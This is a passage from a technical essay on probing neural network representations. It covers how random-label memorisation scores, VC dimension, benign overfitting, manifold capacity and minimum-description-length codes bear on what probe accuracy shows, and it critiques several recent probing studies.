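The best *w* points along the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by its random label. The random signs make the vectors partly cancel, so this sum is typically only about *L*√*n* long. Multiplying by *B* and dividing by *n* gives the bound. The number of coordinates affects the bound only through *L*.

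This *R* can't go straight into the accuracy formula, because halving every weight halves the scores but leaves their signs, and so the predictions, unchanged. A limit on the length of the weight vector restricts memorisation only if the probe has to fit the labels by some margin. If a correct prediction must have a score of at least 1 in the right direction, the expected share of random labels that a probe can fit is at most (1 + *BL*/√*n*)/2. For 40,960 vectors of 4,096 coordinates, each scaled to mean zero and variance one, *L* is 64. With *B* = 1, the expected share is at most 66%.

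Weight decay usually penalises long weight vectors without setting a strict limit. In least squares, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the part of the fit along each direction of the data by

$$a_j = \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda},$$

where *s*ⱼ is the singular value of *X* for that direction, a measure of how much the representations vary along it. Repeating the accuracy calculation under the same assumptions gives the same formula, but with *d* replaced by an effective dimension:

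$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

If the vectors vary equally in all directions, every *a*ⱼ is the same and the effective dimension is still *d*. The penalty then shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which raises the training loss but doesn't change accuracy. If the variation is uneven, the penalty can lower accuracy substantially. For example, if 96 directions keep nearly all of their fit and the other 4,000 keep 1% each, the effective dimension is about 192, and predicted accuracy on 40,960 random labels falls from 63% to 53%.

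The same penalty can therefore restrict a probe severely on one layer and hardly at all on another. Gerace and colleagues likewise found that the loss on random labels depended on the data's covariance once they added regularisation. Becker and colleagues found that weight decay lowered random-label accuracy, but they were training the network at the same time, so its representations may have changed too.

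### Low rank and repeated vectors

If all the representations lie in an *r*-dimensional subspace, *r* replaces *d* in both Cover's formula and the least-squares calculation. A direction with very little variation still counts as a full dimension for an unregularised probe trained to convergence, because a large weight can compensate for the small variation. It counts for much less with weight decay or early stopping, so a plot of the singular values is more informative about a regularised probe's capacity than the dimension *d* of the vectors.

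The rank of the representations is different from the rank of the probe's weight matrix. Pimentel and colleagues point out that limiting the rank of the weights removes some functions from the probe family, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty only makes some functions less likely. With two classes, a rank limit has no effect because a single weight vector already determines the prediction. The limit matters for tasks with many labels, such as the 45-tag task on which Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe had lower control accuracy than their full-rank one.

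Repeated vectors, such as fastText's, violate general position and lower the limit, because a probe must give every copy the same label. With random binary labels, the best expected accuracy is 75% for two copies of a vector and about 54% for 100. Contextual models can also produce repeated vectors. For example, a model that reads only from left to right gives a word the same vector every time it starts a sentence, provided nothing precedes the sentence.

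A researcher can check a probing setup with little compute by labelling each training example by coin toss, fitting an unregularised least-squares probe and comparing its training accuracy with the value calculated for *d* and *n*. A much lower training accuracy suggests repeated vectors, low rank or very uneven leverage. A held-out accuracy clearly different from 50% suggests a fault in the data split or the code.

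### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, an older measure of capacity, is the largest *n* for which the family can label at least one set of *n* points in all 2ⁿ ways. For linear probes it is *d*, or *d* + 1 with a constant term. In the plane, it is three with a constant term, because every set of four points has at least two labellings that no line can produce.

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, compare the VC dimension with separation capacity, the largest *n* for which at least half the labellings are separable for almost every set of *n* points. For linear classifiers without a constant term, the VC dimension is *d* and the separation capacity is 2*d*. The separation capacity can also be smaller than the VC dimension. They describe a feature extractor that leaves some inputs unchanged but maps every input in a certain region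 to the zero vector. The VC dimension is still *d*, because one can choose points outside that region, but the separation capacity is zero, because a sample may fall entirely inside it.

The VC dimension limits Rademacher complexity, which is at most a constant times √(VC dimension/*n*). For linear probes, this bound gives the right rate of decline as the data grow. But as Pimentel and colleagues note, Rademacher complexity depends on the observed inputs, whereas the VC dimension depends on the most favourable possible inputs. The VC dimension is therefore the same for a linear probe on BERT as for one on random word vectors of the same length. If 100 occurrences of "the" share one vector, no probe can be expected to fit more than about 54% of their random labels, but the VC dimension doesn't change.

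## What training accuracy on the real labels shows

Probes often reach 100% accuracy on their training examples. If a probe could have fitted other labels just as well, a perfect score doesn't show whether the vectors encode the property. Otherwise, the labels must follow some pattern in the vectors, though perhaps not the one the researcher had in mind.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

Suppose 1,000 sentences, half true and half false, are each represented by a vector of 4,096 coordinates. The vectors are the rows of a matrix *X*, and *y* holds the labels, coded as +1 and −1. If the rows are linearly independent, *Xw* = *y* has a solution *w* for every *y*. A linear probe can therefore reproduce all 1,000 real labels, and it can do the same for labels assigned by coin toss.

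The memorisation score and the real-label training accuracy are then both 100%. The probe would have fitted the data whether or not the network encodes truth, so the perfect fit is no evidence either way. By Cover's count, this holds for up to nearly twice as many examples as coordinates, or about 8,000 here.

A perfect fit causes a practical problem for logistic regression. If some weight vector puts every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary, doubling the weights always makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. No finite weights are best, so the fitted weights depend on when the software stops. A penalty on large weights solves the problem.

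Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *RAPTOR* to justify a tuned penalty, and they checked how often it applies. They trained linear support vector machines, which maximise the gap between two classes, with very weak regularisation on each combination of six datasets and 28 layers of a language model. In 152 of the 168 combinations, at least one run made no training errors.

They don't say which model the count covers. Two of the models in their benchmark have 28 layers, Gemma-7B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with vectors of 3,072 and 3,584 coordinates. Four of the six datasets also appear in the benchmark, so their separability can be set beside held-out accuracy:

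| Dataset | Probable training examples | Separable layers, of 28 | Gemma: held-out accuracy, chosen layer | Gemma: average over layers | Qwen: held-out accuracy, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (is a city in the stated country?) | 898 | 26 | 98.8% | 90.6% | 99.4% |
| STSA (is a film review positive?) | 4,152 | 26 | 93.2% | 89.2% | 94.6% |
| CounterFact (is a factual statement true?) | 2,400 | 22 | 80.7% | 71.3% | 81.5% |
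| Common (is a common-knowledge claim true?) | 3,600 | 24 | 72.6% | 69.5% | 73.4% |

The example counts are inferred. Gao and colleagues take two of the datasets from *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), which gives sizes for all four, and train on 60% of the data. If they used the same sizes, every training set has fewer than two examples per vector coordinate, and a linear probe could have separated the examples under almost any labels. In that case, separability would not show how well the model represents cities or common knowledge.

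Cities and Common have almost the same number of separable layers, but their held-out accuracies on Gemma are 26 points apart. These accuracies come from logistic regression with a tuned penalty, not from the support vector machines that separated the training data. With a preset penalty, accuracy on Common falls from 72.6% to 65.9%. When the data are separable, many hyperplanes fit them perfectly, so training accuracy can't show which one will predict best.

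### Far more examples than the probe can memorise

Suppose a linear probe fits 90% of the true labels on 163,840 examples, with the same 4,096 coordinates and two equally common classes. A least-squares probe would fit only about 56% of random labels on those examples.

Perhaps a better training procedure would fit more of them. Cover's count limits how many. If linear probes can produce *S* different labellings of the *n* training vectors, a standard result called Massart's lemma implies that the best of these labellings matches random labels with an expected accuracy of at most

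$$\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln S}{n}}\right)\approx 74\%.$$

No linear probe can be expected to do better than that on labels assigned by coin toss, however it is trained. A fit of 90% on the true labels therefore means that they follow some regularity in the vectors.

The calculation assumes that the examples are independent. If 90 questions each appear in eight phrasings, the dataset has 720 rows, but a probe that recognises the question has only 90 answers to memorise.

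The calculation also doesn't identify the regularity. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) studied whether a language model's state just before a decision contains information about the path it doesn't choose. The tasks were small mazes, written as rules with a reward at the end of each path. The probe's first target was the end point of the unchosen path. Before recording any activations, Sion audited 300 pilot mazes and found that this end point always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

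A probe could have learned to find the lowest number without any information about paths. This shortcut works in every maze, so the probe would have fitted a large training set and done just as well on held-out mazes, which is why Sion chose a different target.

### Probes that fit and then fail

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained more flexible probes on much smaller datasets. The paper is about function vectors, which are directions computed from prompts with worked examples. Adding one to a model's hidden state can make the model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf wanted to know whether the hidden states already contained the answers before the vector was added.

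The study covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe has one hidden layer of 1,024 units and predicts the first token of the answer from the model's entire vocabulary. Its score is top-10 accuracy, the share of examples for which the correct token is among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. Every input appears in eight prompt templates, and Nadaf kept all eight in the same split, so no held-out input appeared in the probe's training data.

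Nadaf reports a total of 1,272 probes. The tasks and layers alone account for that number, so it does not include the controls trained on random labels, one for each probe. Of the 1,272 probes, 591 had a top-10 training accuracy of at least 0.95. Nadaf counts 165 of these as generalising, with a held-out accuracy of at least 0.50, and 426 as having collapsed to memorisation, with a held-out accuracy below 0.10.

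The two groups add up to 591, which leaves no probe between 0.10 and 0.50. That would be surprising, because many of the best-layer scores in the paper fall in this range. For example, on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe for capitals scored 0.396 and the best for hypernyms (the broader category a word belongs to) scored 0.441. Either all such probes scored below 0.95 in training, or the 426 include every probe below 0.50. The raw result files would show which is true. In both cases, only 28% of the probes that fitted their training data got at least half of the held-out answers into their top ten.

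Held-out accuracy on the true answers already shows the failure. Nadaf describes this as the asymmetry that Hewitt and Liang's control task was designed to detect, but the control task couldn't have detected it here, because held-out accuracy on that task stays at chance when no held-out input occurs in training.

A collapse in held-out accuracy doesn't show that the answer is missing from the hidden states either. For plurals on the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the best probe scored 0.000, but when Nadaf applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states, the correct token was in the top ten up to 80% of the time. For capitals, the probe also scored 0.000, compared with 93% for the output layer.

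The labels may explain much of this. Of 90 countries, 72 were in the training set, and most of the other 18 have a capital that was never a correct answer in training. The probe has separate output weights for each token, so it can memorise the 72 training answers without learning the weights it needs to produce those capitals.

### High scores from label frequencies

In the object-colour task, the model names the typical colour of an object. On all six models, the best probes reached a held-out top-10 accuracy between 0.82 and 0.88. The controls, which trained on randomly assigned colours, scored even higher at the same layers, from 0.88 to 0.99.

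There are only about eight common colours, so a probe with ten guesses can list nearly all of them for every object. A score of 0.88 on the 17 held-out objects means 15 correct, which a probe could achieve without using the hidden state. Nadaf counts an answer as decodable only if the real probe beats its control by at least 0.05, and so rejects all six results.

The comparison shows the true chance level. For first letters, the best probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 0.912 and its control 0.346, so the probe had found something. On the base Llama, the scores were 0.331 and 0.309, both below the roughly 0.38 expected from ten random guesses among 26 letters. Listing the ten most common training answers would give a similar baseline without training a control.

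Nadaf goes further and concludes that none of the decoders tried could recover object-specific colour information. The scores don't support that, because listing the common colours already scores close to the maximum, so a probe that recovered the colour of every object could hardly do better. Top-1 accuracy would have left room for a difference between the two.

The colour task also affects the count of 165 generalising probes. It accounts for 106 of the 1,272 probes, and label frequencies are the same at every layer, so many of the 165 may be colour probes that passed 0.50 without reading any colours from the hidden states.

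### Benign overfitting

A probe can memorise every training label, including the wrong ones, with little loss of accuracy on new data. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

Suppose each representation has one coordinate that encodes the property, +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and 10,000 further coordinates of independent noise with variance one. There are 100 training examples, and ten of them have the wrong label. The probe is very simple. Its weight vector is the sum of the training vectors, each multiplied by its label:

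$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{100} y_i h_i .$$

The probe fits a training example if the example's score *w*·*h*, multiplied by its label, is positive. The example's own noise contributes about 10,000 to this product, because its vector is part of the sum that gives *w*. The coordinate for the property contributes 36 for each of the 90 correct labels and −36 for each of the ten wrong ones. The total, 2,880, is added for a correctly labelled example and subtracted for a wrongly labelled one. The noise of the other examples adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

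| Example | Typical score × label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training example, correct label | 12,880 ± 1,000 | Fitted |
| Training example, wrong label | 7,120 ± 1,000 | Fitted |
| New example, correct label | 2,880 ± 1,000 | Correct 99.8% of the time |

The probe fits all 100 training labels, including the wrong ones, and still classifies nearly every new example correctly. It can memorise each training label by using the noise specific to that example's vector. New examples have different noise, so this memorisation affects their classification only slightly, while the coordinate for the property affects it in the same way for all of them.

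Removing that coordinate leaves the probe's training accuracy at 100% but lowers its held-out accuracy from 99.8% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore not evidence for or against the representation.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of difference between image networks. A small Inception network and a perceptron with three hidden layers both fitted all of CIFAR10's true training labels, but their accuracy on test images differed by more than 30 percentage points.

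Overfitting isn't always benign. It is benign in the example only because the noise is spread thinly over many more directions than there are training examples. With 200 noise coordinates instead of 10,000, this probe would fail to fit most of the wrong training labels. A probe trained until it fitted them would have to distort its weights much more, and would probably predict less well.

### When a probe can't fit its training data

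If there are fewer examples than coordinates, an unregularised linear probe should fit any labels, so a failure needs explaining. Gao and colleagues used support vector machines and found no separating hyperplane for 16 of their 168 combinations, and some of their runs ended with convergence warnings. They also trained a perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake and eventually separates any separable data. Within 2,000 passes it separated 144 combinations, eight fewer than the support vector machines did, so at least eight of the perceptron's failures came from stopping too soon.

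Repeated vectors are another possible cause. Gao and colleagues represent each text by the vector of its last token. In the network's early layers, that vector depends mostly on the token, so texts that end in the same punctuation mark have nearly identical vectors. No probe can easily separate them if their labels differ. The failure is weak evidence about the concept in either case.

Regularisation and early stopping can also keep a probe from fitting its training data. After changing the target, Sion trained probes to pick out which of six candidates was an intermediate state on the unchosen path. A pair of related mazes counted as correct only if the probe was right about both, so guessing would get about 2.8% of pairs right. The selected probe got 7.1% right in training and 3.0% in validation. A baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice got 26.8% in training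 and 15.6% in validation.

Capacity can't be the whole explanation for the probe's low training accuracy. With 5,376 coordinates and only 2,625 training mazes, a probe of this form without a rank limit could have fitted almost any labels. But the selected probe had a rank of 8 and trained for only five epochs. Early stopping ends training when validation accuracy stops improving, so a probe that doesn't generalise may stop training before it has memorised much. In that case, its low training accuracy is another sign of poor generalisation, not separate evidence that the information is absent.

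Sion later found a fault in the probe's inputs. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed embedding of its label, outside the context of the maze, and with these embeddings couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. Failure on such an easy task is a good reason to suspect the probe, and Sion does not conclude that the model lacks representations of unchosen paths.

A probe's failure to fit the real labels is more informative when there are far more training examples than it can memorise. If real-label accuracy is close to the memorisation score after training has converged, the probe has found almost no regularity it can use. A different kind of probe may still find one. Suppose one direction in the vectors encodes whether a sentence's subject is plural, another encodes whether its verb is plural, and the label is whether the two agree. If all four combinations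 are equally common, a linear probe can get at most three of them right, and one fitted by least squares does no better than guessing. A probe with two hidden units can get all four right. The linear probe fails even though the vectors contain the necessary information, because agreement isn't a weighted sum of the two plurality features.

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a probe that can memorise little will fit only about 90% of the training labels, even if it has learned the true rule. Switching to a more flexible probe may raise training accuracy, but held-out accuracy will hardly change. If this happens, the examples that several kinds of probe get wrong are worth relabelling.

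Some labels in the Common dataset may be ambiguous. *Exploring Concept Depth* says they come from two people's judgments of whether each claim is true, false or neither as a matter of common knowledge. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, held-out accuracy on CounterFact rose from 80.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model to 90.9% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but on Common it rose only from 71.6% to 74.7%. Ambiguous labels would explain the small gain, though the claims may instead be hard. Asking more people to judge a sample of the claims would help to tell which explanation is right. Training accuracy wouldn't help, because in most layers a linear probe can fit the labels whether they are right or wrong.

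## When memorisation scores give the wrong reading

Memorisation scores can't rank probes that all reach 100%. Even when the scores differ, they depend on the vectors and the training run as well as on the probe.

### Too few examples, or too many

With 1,000 training examples of 4,096 coordinates each, even a linear probe has the maximum complexity, so the hypervolume is zero whether the representation is good or bad.

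Measuring the score at several sample sizes fixes this problem. The table compares a linear probe that uses all 4,096 coordinates with one that uses only 256. The scores come from the least-squares formula for two equally common labels.

| Training examples | Score with 256 coordinates | Score with 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 59% | 98% |
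| 20,000 | 55% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 51% | 53% |

One probe has 16 times as many weights as the other, but they tie at 200 examples and are hard to tell apart at a million. The difference is clearest at around 5,000.

Becker and colleagues saw the same effect in image networks. A small linear layer could predict random labels for small subsets of CIFAR-100 but not for all 50,000 training images. With a larger layer, accuracy rose to 100% as they widened the network and then stayed there, so it no longer distinguished the widest networks.

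If every probe reaches 100% training accuracy because there are too few examples, training time may still distinguish them. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that adding hidden units, up to a limit, reduced the number of passes a network needed to fit all the data. Training times are comparable only if the probes use the same optimiser and learning rate.

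### Being able to memorise and doing it

A high memorisation score shows that a probe can memorise its training labels, but not that it does so when the labels are real.

Arpit and colleagues studied this difference after Zhang and colleagues had shown that ordinary image networks can fit random labels. They trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network consistently got some images right and others wrong across runs. With noise, the images differed much less in difficulty, as one would expect if the network had to store each one separately.

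They also randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell. The network had learned the general patterns before it memorised the random labels.

Pimentel and colleagues draw a related distinction between the capacity of a family of probes, which is the set of functions it can represent, and its bias, which is the set of functions that training is likely to reach. They say that memorisation scores and selectivity both estimate a family's capacity "under a specific hyperparameter choice". Neither measure describes what one trained probe did with the real labels.

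Becker and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between random-label accuracy on individual CIFAR-100 images and a score by Feldman and Zhang, which measures how much a network's accuracy on an image depends on having trained on that image. If an image's random label was easy to memorise, the network was hardly more likely to have to memorise its true label. Noise can't explain the low correlation, because repeated estimates of random-label accuracy for the same images had a correlation of about 0.9.

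A more direct test of the tendency to memorise is to randomise a tenth of the training labels, leave the rest true, and score the randomised examples separately. When Becker and colleagues did this on ImageNet, the regularisers that lower random-label accuracy also reduced memorisation of the wrong labels, and strong weight decay nearly eliminated it. The same test on a probe takes one extra training run. If a probe fits 95% of the labels when all of them are shuffled, but only 20% of the randomised tenth, it can memorise but mostly follows the pattern in the true labels.

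However, probes with the capacity to memorise may use it. Only 28% of the probes that fitted Nadaf's small training sets generalised. A high memorisation score is a reason to check for memorisation with held-out accuracy or the partly randomised labels.

### One vector for every occurrence of a word

A low score can mislead too, because the vectors may be what prevents memorisation. FastText gives all tokens of a word the same vector, so even an enormous probe has to give them all the same label. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, of which 11 are determiners, six are nouns and three are verbs, and shuffling distributes the tags like this:

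| Word | Tokens | Determiner | Noun | Verb | Most a probe can get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| run | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three words that occur once | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

The highest possible memorisation score is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Always guessing "determiner" would score 55%, so the probe looks almost unable to memorise anything. But if the true tags for "run" are verb twice and noun once, the same probe can get 19 of the 20 tags right by memorising one tag per word.

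In a larger text, a frequent word's shuffled tags follow the overall tag frequencies more closely, so nearly all the accuracy a probe can gain over guessing comes from rare words.

This limit distorts comparisons with contextual vectors, which don't have it. Suppose a researcher tries only one large probe, and it tags 90% of new tokens correctly with either kind of vector. On contextual vectors its memorisation score is 1.00, which gives a hypervolume of zero. On type-level vectors its score is 0.60, which gives a hypervolume of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The type-level vectors therefore appear far better, even though the probe is equally accurate with both.

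The distortion may have affected some of the results in *Pareto Probing*. These are the hypervolumes for tagging in Marathi:

| Complexity measure | BERT | FastText | Random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Memorisation score | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

In Marathi, BERT is well ahead of random vectors when complexity is measured by the rank or nuclear norm of the weight matrix, but slightly behind them when it is measured by the memorisation score. This may be because a probe on BERT can memorise the tokens of Marathi's small treebank, while random vectors are the same for every occurrence of a word, so a probe can't memorise a separate label for each one. But the measures aren't directly comparable, because the rank and nuclear-norm experiments used only linear probes. In English, BERT's lead over fastText was 0.03 or 0.04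 on all three measures, so the distortion isn't always large.

One could defend the low score on the grounds that memorising individual tokens from fastText really is impossible. That is true, but a tagging probe gains more on new text by memorising words, and fastText makes this easy. A fairer comparison would use one random label per word type and measure accuracy on the training tokens, where both kinds of vector allow 100%. Another option is to rescale the memorisation score:

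$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{guessing rate}}{\text{highest possible score} - \text{guessing rate}}.$$

A probe that scores 60% in the example then gets a rescaled score of 1, because it has memorised everything the vectors allow. But if the highest possible score is barely above the guessing rate, small random differences change the rescaled score a lot.

The problem is milder when the probe labels the relation between two words. Two pairs then have to share a label only if both words are the same, and pairs of words repeat less often than single words.

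### The same probe on different layers

The memorisation score also varies between layers of a contextual network. For example, Becker and colleagues' linear layer predicted almost no random labels from the first block of their vision transformer but many from later blocks.

The first block does little processing, so its output still contains much that is specific to each image, and a lack of information is unlikely to explain the linear layer's failure. The layer apparently couldn't use the information in that form. The failure may also be partly due to too little training, since gradient descent is slow to exploit directions in which the vectors hardly vary.

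Accuracy doesn't always keep rising with depth. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model that Becker and colleagues trained to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers, accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then fell. The same linear probe would therefore count as more complex at layer 7 than at layer 12 if judged by its memorisation score. Li and colleagues found that results on control tasks depend on the network in a similar way.

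An experiment with the vision transformer shows how large the effect can be. Becker and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on features from which the linear layer could predict the random labels. They then froze the network and trained a new linear layer on the same labels. It got 14.65% of them right, compared with about 70% without the penalty. The drop may overstate how much harder memorisation became in general, because the penalty targeted those particular labels. A test with new random labels would settle this.

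### Manifold capacity

Random labels are easier to fit on some vectors than on others, so researchers can also use these labels to study the representation itself. They call a group of vectors, such as a network's vectors for many pictures of the same object, a manifold. Manifold capacity describes how easily a linear classifier can separate whole manifolds.

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) defines manifold capacity using random labels. Each of *P* groups of vectors with *N* coordinates gets a random label of +1 or −1, which all its vectors share. The manifold capacity is the critical ratio *P*/*N* below which, when *P* and *N* are large, a hyperplane can almost always separate the labels and above which it almost never can.

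One way to measure it is to keep the groups fixed and project the vectors onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. If half of the random labellings are still separable at *N*\* dimensions, then

$$\text{manifold capacity} = \frac{P}{N^*}.$$

This also gets around saturation. A researcher with too few examples to exhaust a linear probe can reduce the number of coordinates instead.

If every group is a single point, the capacity is 2, which is Cover's limit of two random labels per weight. If each group has *M* vectors with nothing in common, separating *P* groups is as hard as separating *MP* unrelated points, so the capacity is 2/*M*. Cohen and colleagues found that capacity rose through the layers of trained image networks, to about ten times the level for unrelated points, but hardly rose in an untrained network.

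*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied the measure to 80 common words with 50 occurrences each. By the formulas above, the capacity should lie between 0.04 and 2, so *N*\* should be between 40 and 2,000 dimensions. In BERT, the words were most separable at the embedding layer and became less so as later layers added context. Shared vectors have the opposite effect on the memorisation score, because the more alike a word's vectors are, the easier it is to give them all the same label and the harder it is to give them different ones.

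In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) used manifold capacity to follow a model's reasoning over time. They had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate 256 nested true-or-false expressions, one step at a time. For each step, they grouped the model's hidden states by whether the correct result was true or false.

Capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, less sharply, when a later step required the result. Between these rises, linear probe accuracy stayed above 90% for the next two steps. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model retains a result for some time but arranges it for easy use only when a computation requires it.

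Capacity could also fall because the result has become less prominent, whether or not the model is managing its representations for later use. Random projection favours directions in which the vectors vary a lot. If a result remains encoded along a direction with little variation, other differences between the vectors can hide it after projection, while a trained probe can still find it.

Chun and colleagues also calculated capacity for the true labels instead of random ones. This capacity measures how easily the vectors can be separated by one property, so it should be compared with the capacity for arbitrary labels. For 256 unrelated vectors, Cover's count gives an *N*\* of about 128, so the baseline is 2/128, or about 0.016. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses another set of labellings, each separating one category from all the rest. Because the labellings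 differ, capacities from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Training time and dropout

Changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the number of passes can change a probe's memorisation score even if its architecture stays the same.

Dropout can greatly reduce memorisation. Arpit and colleagues trained image networks with several kinds of regularisation and compared training accuracy on random labels with validation accuracy on real ones. Dropout best limited memorisation without reducing accuracy on the real labels, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs. The probes in *Pareto Probing* varied in both dropout and size, so one with a low memorisation score may be a large network with heavy dropout.

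Early stopping can invalidate a memorisation score. Many researchers stop training a probe when its validation accuracy stops improving. With shuffled labels, validation accuracy never rises above chance, so this rule ends training almost immediately and makes any probe look simple.

There are two reasonable points at which to stop the shuffled run. Stopping after as many training steps as the real run shows how much the probe could have memorised in that time. Training until the loss stops falling comes closer to measuring how much the architecture can memorise at all. The two results can differ considerably. Arpit and colleagues found that noise took longer to fit than real data, and that the difference grew with the size of the dataset. A memorisation score should therefore be reported with the stopping rule, the number of steps, the optimiser and the dropout rate.

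### The range of complexity

A hypervolume depends on the range of complexity it covers. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues had to choose one. They set the limit at 400 for tagging and relation labels and at 700 for parsing, and divided each area by the maximum.

The choice of limit on the nuclear norm can change which representation has the larger hypervolume. Suppose probes on one representation have an accuracy of 0.80 at every norm, while probes on another have 0.70 below a norm of 250 and 0.90 above it. The first representation has the larger hypervolume with a limit of 400 (0.80 against 0.78), but the second does with a limit of 700 (0.83 against 0.80).

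Memorisation scores can't exceed 1, so the hypervolume doesn't need an arbitrary upper limit on complexity. But it still depends on the simplest probe the researcher tries. Suppose that probe has a memorisation score of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.97. Adding a narrower probe with a score of 0.20 and an accuracy of 0.96 would raise the hypervolume by 0.20 × 0.96, or about 0.19, without any change in the representation. That increase is larger than BERT's lead over fastText in English parsing.

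Researchers should use the same set of probes and the same limits for every representation they compare. Pimentel and colleagues also advise against reporting hypervolumes without the curves they are computed from.

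## Scores that reward fitting only when it predicts

Memorising labels raises a probe's training accuracy, and held-out accuracy doesn't reflect how many examples the probe needed to learn the task. If the probe has to predict each label before training on it, a score can use every training label without rewarding memorisation.

### Sending the labels in blocks

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the description length of the labels, which is the number of bits it takes to send them to someone who already has the representations. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0.15 bits for *p* = 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 6.6 bits for 0.01, so confident mistakes add many bits to the description length.

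At the start, the receiver has no trained probe. In the online code, both sides train one as they go:

1. Put the training examples in random order and divide them into blocks, with small blocks first and larger ones later.
2. Send the labels of the first block without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes.
3. Have both sides train the same probe, from the same random seed, on all the labels sent so far.
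4. Send the next block, paying −log₂ *p* for each label under that probe.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$ and $\theta_s$ is the probe trained on the first $t_s$ examples, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_i\mid h_i).$$

The sender never transmits the probe's weights, because the receiver can train an identical probe. The transmission is imaginary, and researchers only calculate how long it would be.

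Suppose there are 800 examples in four equally common classes. The table compares the true labels with random labels drawn separately for each example. The losses on the true labels are invented, but they fall as a probe's losses normally do with more data.

| Labels in the block | True labels: bits each | True labels: total | Random labels: bits each | Random labels: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
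| 100 (no probe yet) | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 3.3 | 330 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 3.3 | 660 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 3.3 | 1,320 |
| All 800 | | 500 | | 2,510 |

Sending each label with 2 bits, which Voita and Titov call the uniform code, would take 1,600 bits. The true labels compress to less than a third of that, while the random labels take more than 1,600 bits.

If the probe memorises every random label it receives, its training accuracy is 100% at each stage, but its confident predictions on the next block are right only a quarter of the time. If it gives one class a probability of 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each, the code averages 3.3 bits per label. A probe that had memorised nothing and gave each class a probability of 0.25 would use 2 bits per label. Memorising can therefore lengthen the code for random labels, but it can't shorten it.

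No other code would do better on average, because all 4⁸⁰⁰ labellings are equally likely. For any code, the chance of saving *k* bits or more on random labels is at most 2⁻ᵏ. If real labels compress by 20 bits, the chance that random labels would compress as much is below one in a million, and no control run is needed to establish this. A researcher who tries 100 probe settings and keeps the shortest code should add log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to its length to tell the receiver which setting to use.

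The uniform code is too easy a baseline when some classes are more common than others. With an 80–20 split between two classes, a code based only on those proportions averages 0.72 bits per label instead of 1. A probe can therefore save 28% over the uniform code without using any information from the representations.

In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in a real network. They gave sine waves to Chronos-Bolt, a time-series forecasting model, and trained online probes to identify each wave's frequency band. In the four decoder blocks, the true labels compressed almost completely. Uniformly random labels took at least as many bits as the uniform code.

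Pagani and colleagues write that substantial compression of the random labels would have indicated memorisation, and they take the lack of it as confirmation that the probe is selective. But if each example received its own random label, as their description suggests, the control can't support that conclusion, for the same reason that shuffled labels scored on held-out data can't.

### Sending the weights

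Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which the sender does transmit the probe. The two sides agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that need a precise value and wide for the rest. The length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)\big].$$

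The first term is the number of bits for the weights, and the second is the number of bits for the labels. A weight adds no bits if its distribution stays equal to the prior, but many if training has to fix it precisely.

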